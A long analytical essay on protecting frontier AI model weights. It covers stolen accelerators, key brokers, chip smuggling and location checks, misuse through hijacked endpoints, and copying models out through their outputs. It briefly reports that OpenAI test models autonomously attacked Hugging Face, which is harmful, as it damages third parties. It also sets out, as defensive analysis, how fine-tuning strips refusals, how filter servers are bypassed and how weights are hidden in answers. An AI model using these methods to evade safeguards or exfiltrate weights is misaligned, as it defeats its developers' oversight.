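An H100's identity key is stored in its fuses, so the chip keeps the key through power loss, transport and years of storage. Its certificate and firmware also stay with it when it is moved. The chip remains on the developer's list of approved hardware until someone deletes its entry.

A stolen accelerator loses everything that made the weights readable. Gu and colleagues describe a reset that deletes the GPU's session keys and wipes its memory before the rest of the server can access it. The 62.5 GB of weights in HBM also fade once the power is off, except for the short-lived traces that a cold-boot attack would need. The data key was never on the GPU, and the CVM that held it is gone once the server loses power.

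A GPU pulled from a rack can therefore prove what it is, but it contains no usable weights. To run the model, the thief needs the ciphertext and a fresh copy of the data key.

### Four thefts

Suppose the trillion-parameter model runs on sixteen H100s in two servers. The broker accepts only listed chips and checks attestation only when a server starts.

| What the thief takes | Does the model still run? | For how long? |
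|---|---|---|
| One GPU | No | Not at all |
| One server, with no network access | No | Not at all, though half the weights stay in memory while the power lasts |
| Both servers, the ciphertext and a live link to the broker | Yes | Until the first restart after the developer cuts them off, possibly months |
| The same, with the key stored on site | Yes | Until the hardware wears out, possibly years |

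The theft of one GPU stops the rightful operator's copy of the model, so the operator should notice it soon. It could still be serious if the list of approved hardware names only GPUs. The thief could put the stolen H100 into their own server and present it to the broker along with that server's genuine CPU. The broker would recognise the GPU and send the data key to the thief's server. The list should therefore also include the operator's CPUs.

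A stolen server may have the ciphertext on its disks, but it can't decrypt the weights without the broker. A thief could try to keep the already decrypted weights in memory by running the server on batteries during the move. Eight H100s can use 5.6 kilowatts at full load, so this would take a lot of equipment, and the server would still hold only 500 GB, half the model. A server with eight B300s could hold the whole model, and would keep working as long as the thief kept it powered and cool and its software didn't need the network.

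A government or armed group that takes over the building gets a working cluster. The servers keep running, so removing their chips from the approved list has no effect until a crash, an update or a power cut forces a restart. If the software has to renew its permission every hour, as a Weight Custody Manifest can require, the model should stop within an hour of the developer withdrawing permission. Thieves who move the cluster have to switch it off, which erases the decrypted weights, so the developer has until the servers come back online to update the list. In both cases, the new holders also need an account that the serving software accepts to use the model.

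Customers who want to run a model on a network with no outside connection have to keep the data key on site, typically in a form that only the same machine running the same software can open. A thief who takes such a customer's cluster can restart it at will, and the developer cannot reach it. An expiry date helps only if the software has a reliable clock, and the thief may be able to set it back.

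Hardware failures would eventually stop the model, because the thief can't add replacement chips to the list of those approved to decrypt it. But thirteen H100s have 1,040 GB of memory, which is just enough for the weights. If the software can redistribute the weights across the remaining GPUs, the thief could lose three of the sixteen and the model would still fit.

### Who holds the chip

An attestation report covers the chip's firmware, driver and settings, but not its location or its owner's name. Moving the chip to another building or selling it changes none of what the report covers. NVIDIA's design also accounts for GPUs being moved. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the host may detach a GPU, reattach it or assign it to a different CVM.

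The quickest remedy is for the developer to delete the stolen CPUs and GPUs from its own list of approved hardware, which it can do within minutes of learning of the theft. NVIDIA could also revoke the GPUs' certificates, which would protect other developers whose brokers accept any genuine H100. But NVIDIA would first have to confirm the theft, since a false report could disable a rival's hardware. Revocation would also hurt anyone who had bought a stolen chip in good faith.

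Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the theft. The developer can have servers check in every few minutes and suspend any that go silent. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring machines confirm that they are still near each other without revealing where they are. This would expose the theft of one server, but not of a whole cluster that the thieves kept together.

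### Honest outages

One objection to compulsory check-ins is that they add another way for the service to fail. A broken cable or a faulty key broker can look like a theft because it also stops a server from checking in, and the rightful users then lose the model. NVIDIA says confidential computing is no defence against denial of service, because whoever runs the machines can always cut the power or the network.

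Longer permissions reduce this problem. If each permission lasts 24 hours and servers renew it every hour, a running server always has at least 23 hours left, so outages shorter than that don't stop it. But a stolen cluster can also run for up to 24 hours after the developer stops renewing its permission. Two-hour permissions would limit the thief to two hours, but an outage of just over an hour could then stop legitimate servers.

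A day seems reasonable for the developer's own guarded data center, and an hour or two for a customer's building. Neither setting helps a server that crashes during an outage, because the server can't restart without the broker. Running brokers in several places makes this problem less likely. Keeping an emergency key on site solves it, but also lets a thief who takes the cluster restart it.

### How often chips go astray

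Large numbers of accelerators end up with people who shouldn't have them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that AI chips reach unauthorised countries, including China, but says the exact volume is unknown. Chinese companies obtained over $1 billion of smuggled NVIDIA GPUs in three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*.

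Recent prosecutions give an idea of the scale:

- In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro Computer with smuggling at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, as reported by Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*.
- Four US cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026 involve about $974 million of chips and servers, according to Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*. Prosecutors charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty.
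- In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 of NVIDIA's B300 servers. They called a senior NVIDIA manager the scheme's "central figure" (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)).

The Super Micro case is too big to be one of Faisal's four, so together these US cases cover about $3.5 billion. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* may describe one of the four, so the total excludes its $300 million. Most of these cases are still allegations. If the 130 servers in Taiwan had eight GPUs each, that scheme involved 1,040 GPUs, enough to run 130 copies of the example model.

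In these cases the smugglers allegedly bought or sold hardware under false pretences, rather than taking it from a data center where it was running someone's model. The figures are therefore strong evidence against using a broker that accepts any genuine H100 or B300, and weaker evidence against using one that accepts only specific listed machines.

A developer can still approve the wrong chips when it adds a new customer's machines to its list. Faisal describes a front company that buys the chips, paperwork that names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia who sends the shipment on to China. A developer that approved chips based on such paperwork would itself be giving the smugglers access.

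Visiting the site is safer, but the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used fake equipment to deceive a US inspector. Checking by eye is also a lot of work. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* mentions one inspection involving 2,107 servers. An inspector could instead have every GPU sign a fresh challenge, which an empty case can't do. A more sophisticated fake could forward the challenge to the real GPU in another country, but the distance would make the reply arrive late.

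### Timing the reply

The same delay can show roughly where a chip is without a visit. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. A thief can only slow the reply down. Shanghai is about 12,000 km from Virginia, so a chip there would need at least 80 milliseconds to answer a server in Virginia.

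GPS is less suitable because its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out.

A timed reply isn't precise enough to identify a building. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its reply adds 150 km to the possible distance. The check would catch a cluster that thieves had shipped overseas, but probably not one they had moved across town, and it can't reveal a seizure if the chips stay where they are. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the related objection that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

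The check also fails if someone has extracted the chip's identity key, because a cheap computer near the timing server could then respond in the chip's place.

Developers have demonstrated location verification on H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET is more guarded, describing the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It thinks the best available method is to use timed replies and follow up suspicious results with physical inspections, but that this method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands.

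For protecting weights, a timed reply is worth adding to the conditions for releasing the key, since a developer already knows where its approved servers should be. It should supplement the list of chips.

### NVIDIA and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data, according to Transformer, but it has not endorsed a requirement to use it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman co-sponsoring the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could implement the bill's tracking measures (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the same measures "potentially infeasible" in March.

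Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that version would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A House committee passed a revised text in March 2026, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the bill becoming law, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. Options include timed replies and periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection seems right, especially given the alleged use of fake equipment.

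In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). If the Act passes in December with the one-year deadline intact, the requirement may not apply until December 2027.

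Even then, the law would do little for a developer whose servers are in the United States, because it covers chips that go abroad. Nor would it stop a stolen chip from working. NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The bill's supporters agree, and Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. A developer doesn't need either one to protect its model, since the key broker can withhold the key while the chip stays usable for everything else.

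Data centers without an outside connection can't answer timed challenges, so the Center for AI Safety suggests on-site audits for them. Auditors might discover that a cluster with locally stored keys has disappeared, but by then the thief could have been using the model for months.

### FACEB13D and the limits of vendor locks

Location software works only if the person holding the chip can't change it. One of NVIDIA's older cards suggests this may be hard to ensure. The CMP 170HX, sold from 2021 for mining cryptocurrency, contains the same chip as the A100 data-center accelerator, but NVIDIA disabled most of its memory and computing power. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 13 September 2026) describes how a group of researchers unlocked 64 GB of memory and the card's full 200 trillion operations per second.

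They worked as follows:

1. NVIDIA ships two encrypted versions of the card's firmware, one for production and one for testing. Both use a weak mode of AES that turns identical 16-byte blocks into identical ciphertext.
2. The researchers noticed a repeating pattern in the test version and realised that it stood for the zeros that fill unused space.
3. This gave them a way to check guesses at the test key. It turned out to be a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant that begins 0123456789ABCDEF.
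4. They decrypted the test code, found a memory bug in it and used that bug to take over the card's security processor.

Nobody broke AES here. NVIDIA had chosen a guessable key, a mistake that a developer avoids by generating its data key at random.

Two other researchers defeated the card's restrictions. *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (King of Computer Media, 2026) explains that in June, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a similar software attack that didn't need NVIDIA's signing keys. In November, Kate went further by disturbing the chip's power supply at a precise moment, which made it possible to blow any of its fuses (*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, 2026). Blowing some of these fuses removes restrictions, although a blown fuse ought to make a chip more restricted. Kate's card ended up with 80 GB of memory and ran one benchmark 18% faster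 than a standard A100. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that other owners have repeated this using a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a cheap hobbyist circuit board.

NVIDIA's restrictions on this mining card lasted about five years, and then three published attacks appeared within six months. Hackers have also removed a speed limit from three generations of consumer GPUs (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*). A thief with stolen accelerators could likewise spend years looking for a way around a location check.

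The researchers changed what the chip would do by unlocking the card, but they didn't extract the identity key that would let another machine impersonate it. Kate's unlocked cards perform like A100s, but the driver lists them only as "NVIDIA Graphics Device". They couldn't pass attestation as H100s either, because NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the H100's generation. The H100's security processor also has a different design, so the same bugs may not exist there.

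The software attacks are still a warning because they gave outsiders control of a security processor. On the H100, only one such processor, SEC2, can read the identity key. An attacker who ran their own code on SEC2 might be able to read the key, or make SEC2 sign false reports without reading the key. Nobody has publicly done this to an H100. King of Computer Media reports that Pry's paper raises the same concern about confidential computing on newer GPUs.

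A laboratory could also try to read the key directly from the silicon. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues used a focused ion beam to recover data from a type of write-once memory that manufacturers had long described as highly secure. They did not test an NVIDIA GPU. The A100 uses a different kind of fuse, and the H100's circuits are much smaller than the ones they examined, so their result shows only that permanent storage inside a chip isn't automatically safe.

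A thief who wants only the identity key doesn't need the chip to work afterward. Operators should also take broken and retired accelerators off the approved list, because a GPU that can no longer run a model may still contain a readable key.

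## Misusing the model through a compromised authorised endpoint

An attacker can misuse a model through an authorised endpoint, an interface that lets approved users query or fine-tune the model, without stealing a chip, a key or a file. If someone can do serious damage this way, the sixth premise, that permitted use is not itself the harm, is false.

Encryption can't prevent this misuse, because an endpoint has to run the model on decrypted weights. When a request arrives, a gateway checks the sender's credential and the CVM passes the text to the GPUs, which process it using weights that have been decrypted since the server started. The key broker may have released the key weeks earlier. Attestation doesn't help either, because it shows the developer which machine is running the model, not who is sending the requests.

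The damage depends on whether the attacker has a user's account, an administrator's credential, control of the server that applies the safety filters, or permission to fine-tune the model.

### A stolen user account

Anyone with a user's password, session or API key can ask the model whatever that user could. The same usage limits and safety filters apply, and the logs record the requests under the victim's name.

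Thieves can sell this access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly. They used them to enter accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what the services could do. They then resold access with instructions for making prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities.

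Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and got a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its complaint, Microsoft alleges that one of them controlled a source code repository and stolen Azure API keys. An informant told Microsoft's lawyers that one of the group's proxies had over 3,500 users, but Microsoft published the tip without confirming the number.

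Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim company with almost $1 million in costs. Techzine reports that decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. These sessions are evidence of demand, but they don't show how often thieves succeed against real companies.

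A password or API key is only text, so it is easy to steal. Passkeys and physical security keys are harder to steal because the private key normally stays on a device, which signs a fresh challenge at each sign-in. AIChief's *OpenAI adds stronger security features for users at high-risk of hacks* reports that users who enrol in OpenAI's advanced security settings can use passkeys or physical security keys to sign in to ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

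Such hardware-bound credentials stop a thief who has only the password, but not one who controls the user's laptop or steals the session after sign-in, nor an approved user with bad intentions. A program that calls the model automatically can't tap a security key, but it can use a private key in its own server's security chip or credentials that expire quickly.

A user account can also give access to more than the model. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) report that on 25 July 2026 they took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach OpenAI's internal code. The three work for Hacktron, a security company, and proved their access by proposing a change to the code without reading anything sensitive.

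*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a June attack that exploited outdated image software on OpenAI's user forum and a flaw in the sign-on system that employees used for both the forum and internal systems. OpenAI released a patch within 14 hours of hearing about the attack. Passkeys might not have prevented this, since the sign-on flaw was in the system that manages employees' accounts.

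### An administrator's credential

An attacker with a customer's cloud administrator credential can often create new accounts, switch on models and raise limits. Sugue reports that several victims had never activated the AI services that appeared on their bills.

Red Sky Alliance describes an attacker who used a leaked administrator key to create a new identity, subscribe it to models on Amazon's marketplace and start using them. Removing only the leaked key might not end such an attack, because the new identity can have its own credentials.

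An attacker can start with a less privileged credential. In one attack that Sysdig investigated, the intruder found credentials in publicly accessible storage and gained higher privileges in less than 10 minutes. They then moved through 19 identities in the victim's account and ran models on Bedrock, Amazon's hosted AI service.

Business Standard (2026) describes a similar case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. The service at first denied the attacker access to its models, but the attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised their own permissions and completed the steps needed to unlock the models. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

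An attacker can get more output from a compromised endpoint than from a stolen copy, at least for a while, because a cloud provider has far more hardware than most thieves and the victim pays for its use. Sugue reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At $5 per million tokens, $100,000 buys 20 billion tokens. A thief running a stolen copy on sixteen accelerators, at a total of 5,000 tokens a second, would need about 46 days to produce that many.

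Rate limits reduce this advantage. In one of Sugue's cases, an attacker made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. A limit of 1,000 calls an hour would have kept the total under 8,000. But the limit has to cover the whole organisation, because an administrator can get around per-account limits by creating more accounts. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing.

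The stolen credential must also not be able to raise the limit. The cloud provider could require a second person's approval for large increases, or delay them by a day. A delay would annoy honest customers when their demand suddenly rose, so it makes most sense for the most dangerous models.

Unusual behaviour can also reveal a stolen credential. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes an alert that triggers when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then uses one within 15 minutes. This pattern is suspicious because most legitimate programs on Bedrock use short-lived credentials. An attacker could avoid the alert by waiting more than 15 minutes between the two steps.

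An administrator at the developer can do more damage than a customer's administrator, because they may be able to exempt an account from the safety filters or delete its logs. The precautions for people who control the key broker, such as requiring two approvals, also make sense for administrators with these powers.

### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

The clearest case involving a restricted frontier model is that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day it was announced.

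*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from information in an earlier leak about Anthropic's practices. The group reportedly used Mythos continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story was published two weeks after the announcement. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone copied the weights, despite the word "leaked" in its title.

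Anthropic initially said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. It had found no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's systems, according to The Next Web. By 28 April, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, had reported that three people gained access and that Anthropic had revoked it.

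The contractors who used Mythos without its biology filters had access for roughly two weeks before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic then shut them out in 90 minutes, so revoking access faster would have made almost no difference. Noticing on the second day would have prevented most of the use.

Keeping the list of users short is hard even for a restricted model. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, who called the forum group's access "bound to happen". Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 companies, and Lindner thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but his only argument was that a random online group had done so.

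### Control of the safety filters

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes the weights, and can also run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker who controls the server running the filters can disable them or send requests straight to the model. The trained refusals remain, so the attacker still has to find prompts that get around them.

If the same server writes the logs, the attacker may be able to erase the evidence. They may also see other users' conversations. If the filter server is outside the CVM, they still can't read the weights, unlike someone who exploits a flaw in the approved inference server.

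The filters are especially exposed when a customer hosts the model. In NVIDIA's design, the customer controls callers, network paths and logs, and the developer has no access to the customer's operational logs. This protects the customer's business information, but it also means the customer could let anyone use the model, or use it for something forbidden, without the developer finding out. If the software has to renew its permission, the developer can cut off the whole installation, but may have no way to single out one bad user.

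The developer can prevent some of this by putting the filters inside the attested environment. The CVM's measurement would then cover the filter program as well as the inference server. If the host removed the filter and restarted the machine, the measurement would change and the broker would withhold the key. The model should also accept requests only from the filter, or the host could bypass it.

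A measurement won't reveal that somebody has turned the filter off through an ordinary setting after start-up. The measured software therefore has to fix the important settings in advance, or accept only changes the developer has signed. The filter, like a video decoder, has to process untrusted input, so it is safer in a separate attested CVM, away from the weights. The model's CVM can check the filter's attestation before accepting requests from it.

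Some users want to keep their prompts secret from the developer, too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe systems in which only the user and the model can read the conversation, and the user can verify that the software doesn't save it for others to read. A filter inside the protected environment can still block a request, but the developer's staff can't review the conversation afterwards unless the software sends them a copy, which users who want secrecy would object to. For the most dangerous models, it seems reasonable to tell users that the system will report certain requests, and to let those who won't accept this use a weaker model.

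### Fine-tuning away the refusals

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. A customer might use it to teach a model their company's technical vocabulary. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider trains and runs the model, so the customer never needs the base weights.

An attacker can use the same service to weaken the model's trained refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the official interface for less than $0.20. The resulting model followed nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less severely, so a customer can weaken them by accident.

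The provider can inspect the training data, but an attacker can disguise it. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues weakened GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it on examples that each looked harmless. The fine-tuned model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and the method evaded safety tests and filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

Both experiments used models that are now old, so the prices and success rates may not apply to current ones. They still show that access to fine-tuning can be much more dangerous than access to the chat interface. A developer could limit fine-tuning to customers whose identities it has checked, or offer it only for less capable models. The second option gives more protection, because checking a customer's identity doesn't prevent someone from stealing that customer's account later.

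The attacker doesn't get a usable model to take away. One common fine-tuning method leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of corrections to them, called an adapter. If a base weight is 0.80 and the adapter's correction is −0.05, the model calculates with 0.75. Someone who has only the −0.05 can't work out the 0.80 or the 0.75.

An adapter is also far too small to contain the base model. Suppose one layer is a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of weights, or 100 million weights. An adapter can store its corrections as two thin grids, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000, which the computer multiplies together to get a correction for every weight. The thin grids contain 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many as the layer. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole one-terabyte model would take up about 3.2 GB. A thief couldn't run it alone, and it wouldn't work properly on a different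 model, because its corrections only make sense for the weights it was trained with.

If the attacker stole the base weights as well, the adapter would save them some work. But they could then fine-tune the model themselves without anyone checking the training examples.

### How use in place compares with a copy

The table assumes that the provider keeps the weights and that the attacker has only the access named in each row.

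| What the attacker has | How long it lasts | Volume | Who can see the use | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Until someone revokes it | The user's limit | The provider, if it keeps logs | Whatever applies to that user |
| Customer's cloud administrator credential | Until someone removes it and every identity it created | The organisation's limit, or more | The provider, though the attacker may disable the customer's logs | Usually the same as for a user |
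| Control of the filter server | Until the operator regains control | Up to the model servers' capacity | Possibly nobody, if the attacker can erase logs | Trained refusals only |
| Fine-tuning access | Until the provider deletes the tuned model | The account's limit | The provider, which also has the training data | Weakened refusals, and filters that may miss disguised requests |
| Copy of the weights | Indefinitely | Limited by the thief's hardware | Only the thief | None that the thief can't try to remove |

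A stolen copy of the weights becomes outdated, but an attacker who keeps access to an endpoint may get each new model as the developer releases it.

### Is misuse in place a lesser harm?

Developers can reasonably argue that misuse through a compromised endpoint is less serious than theft of a copy of the model, because they can end it. The argument is strong for harms that depend on continued use. Someone running a fraud scheme needs the model every day, and has to find another stolen account if the developer closes the first. A thief with a copy can keep using the model and pass it to others.

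After an attacker's access ends, the developer can still read the logs. If the attacker asked the model to look for flaws in a bank's software, the developer can warn the bank. The developer could not do this for a stolen copy running on a private server, because it would not have the logs.

But an attacker keeps any answers they got before their access was revoked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An attacker who found one of them first could have kept exploiting it until Mozilla released a patch, even if Anthropic had closed the attacker's account an hour later. Rate limits offer little protection, since one useful answer may be enough.

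Models that act on their own can also take many actions in a short time. In July 2026, research models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days. The attack didn't involve stolen access, but at the same pace, two weeks of access would allow almost 100,000 actions. OpenAI afterwards deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access, which could prevent further attacks but not undo the earlier ones.

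Biological weapons fall in between. An attacker could get dangerous instructions in one conversation, but would probably have more questions when an experiment failed weeks later. Cutting off their access would then deny them useful help. With a stolen copy of the model, they could keep asking until they succeeded or gave up.

A stolen copy is therefore worse overall, but the difference can be close to zero for an attack that takes only a few hours. A developer that relies on cutting off access should plan for everything an attacker could do before anyone notices. In the case of the contractors using Mythos Preview, noticing took roughly two weeks. The most important filters should apply to every account by default, including those of contractors and staff, with exemptions only for people who need them.

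An attacker can also save the model's answers in bulk for distillation, so even temporary access can leave them with something permanent.

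## Copying the model out through its outputs

A model's answers have to leave the protected environment in a form that users can read, and they are the same whether or not the developer encrypts the stored weights. Encryption therefore doesn't limit what someone can learn or carry off through them. Three things can leave this way:

- the exact weights, if an attacker controls the software that sends the answers;
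- a small part of the exact weights, which an outsider calculates from the answers;
- an imitation, which an outsider makes by training another model on the answers (distillation).

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An attacker who has taken over the inference server inside the CVM and can read the weights still has to send a terabyte out of the building. The operator can slow this down by capping outbound traffic.

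| Outbound limit | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 144 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB per second (a one-gigabit connection) | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 1.7 days |
| 10 KB per second | 3.2 years | 5.5 months |

The compressed size comes from a method in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies compress models in ways that keep them fast to run, but a thief can compress much further and repair the damage afterwards with some extra training. Brown and colleagues cut a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The example model uses 8 bits per weight, so the same method would shrink it about sevenfold.

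Nobody has shown that this works on a trillion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, though it got only a twentieth as much retraining. However, Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that 0.1 bits per weight may be enough for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test the model's abilities. If 0.1 bits per weight were also enough for the trillion-parameter example, the thief would need to move only 12.5 GB, which would take about two weeks at 10 KB per second.

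An operator has to set the limit high enough to let customers' answers through. The example's two servers send 20 KB of text per second, at 5,000 tokens per second and about four bytes per token. A hundred copies of the model send 2 MB per second in total, and an attacker who controls all of them can have each send a different hundredth of the weights, so the limit has to cover all copies of a model together.

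Compressing the answers is one way to tighten the limit on output. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a lower limit hurts customers less than it hurts a thief. It also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which writes the full text and gets only very short answers from the stronger model.

RAND asks for hardware limits on output rate at SL4 and above. Anthropic announced controls on outbound bandwidth in a 2025 publication, which *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites. Outsiders would need to know the rate these controls allow to judge how much protection they give.

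No practical limit on output rate protects the data key, because an attacker can send out its 32 bytes in about 3 milliseconds at 10 KB per second. The loader should therefore erase the key before the server accepts any requests.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

If the operator also checks that outgoing traffic looks like normal answers, the attacker can use steganography, which means hiding the weights inside such answers. For example, the server can write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1 wherever either word fits, and an accomplice with an ordinary account can read off the bits.

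Brown and colleagues estimate that up to a tenth of the data in an answer can carry hidden information. They assume that a user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, and that an attacker could run at most 200,000 fake accounts without arousing suspicion. On these assumptions, the attacker could extract at most 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits, or 600 MB, a day. The table applies their estimates to the example model.

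| What each account receives daily | 1 TB | Compressed to 144 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 4.6 years | 8 months |
| Text and one image | 33 days | 5 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 40 hours | 6 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1 hour | 9 minutes |

These figures are close to the best case for the attacker, who would probably have far fewer accounts. But comparing the rows still shows that a model that produces only text is much easier to protect. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest generating images, speech and video on separate machines that don't hold the language model's weights.

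A slower theft also gives the operator more time to notice it. If the operator has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief has about a 19% chance of finishing the uncompressed text-only theft unnoticed. With compression, the chance rises to 79%.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the model's output tokens. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator records the seed, a separate server can later run the same prompt through the same model and should get the same tokens, except for a few changed by small rounding differences. An attacker who swaps "large" for "big" to send a bit has to hide the swap among those differences.

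In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, this check reduced the hidden information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the traffic. With 1,000 GB of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues assume the weights can't be compressed, but if the thief first shrinks them to 144 GB, the theft would take about a month.

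The check assumes that the attacker has no other way to get data out, can't predict which answers the operator will test, and can't alter the logs. The checking server also needs its own unencrypted copy of the weights, so it becomes another place where they are decrypted.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version that can test every response as it arrives while keeping false alarms rare. It quickly caught attackers who didn't use the seed. Some attackers who used the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for at least 250 responses. That rate is far too slow for copying a terabyte, but at 0.03 bits per token, an attacker could send a 256-bit key in about 8,500 tokens.

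### Calculating the final layer from the answers

Outsiders with ordinary accounts have also recovered exact weights, though only for a small part of a model. The best-known case is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The model then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

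Take a tiny model with a three-token vocabulary and a single internal number, which the last layer multiplies by 2, 3 and 5. Different prompts produce different internal numbers:

| Internal number (hidden) | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 4, 6, 10 |
| 3 | 6, 9, 15 |

An attacker who sees only the scores notices that every row is a multiple of the same list. This shows that the model has one internal number and that the weights of its last layer are in the ratio 2:3:5. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 2, 3 and 5 or 4, 6 and 10, which matters little because the rest of the model could compensate for either.

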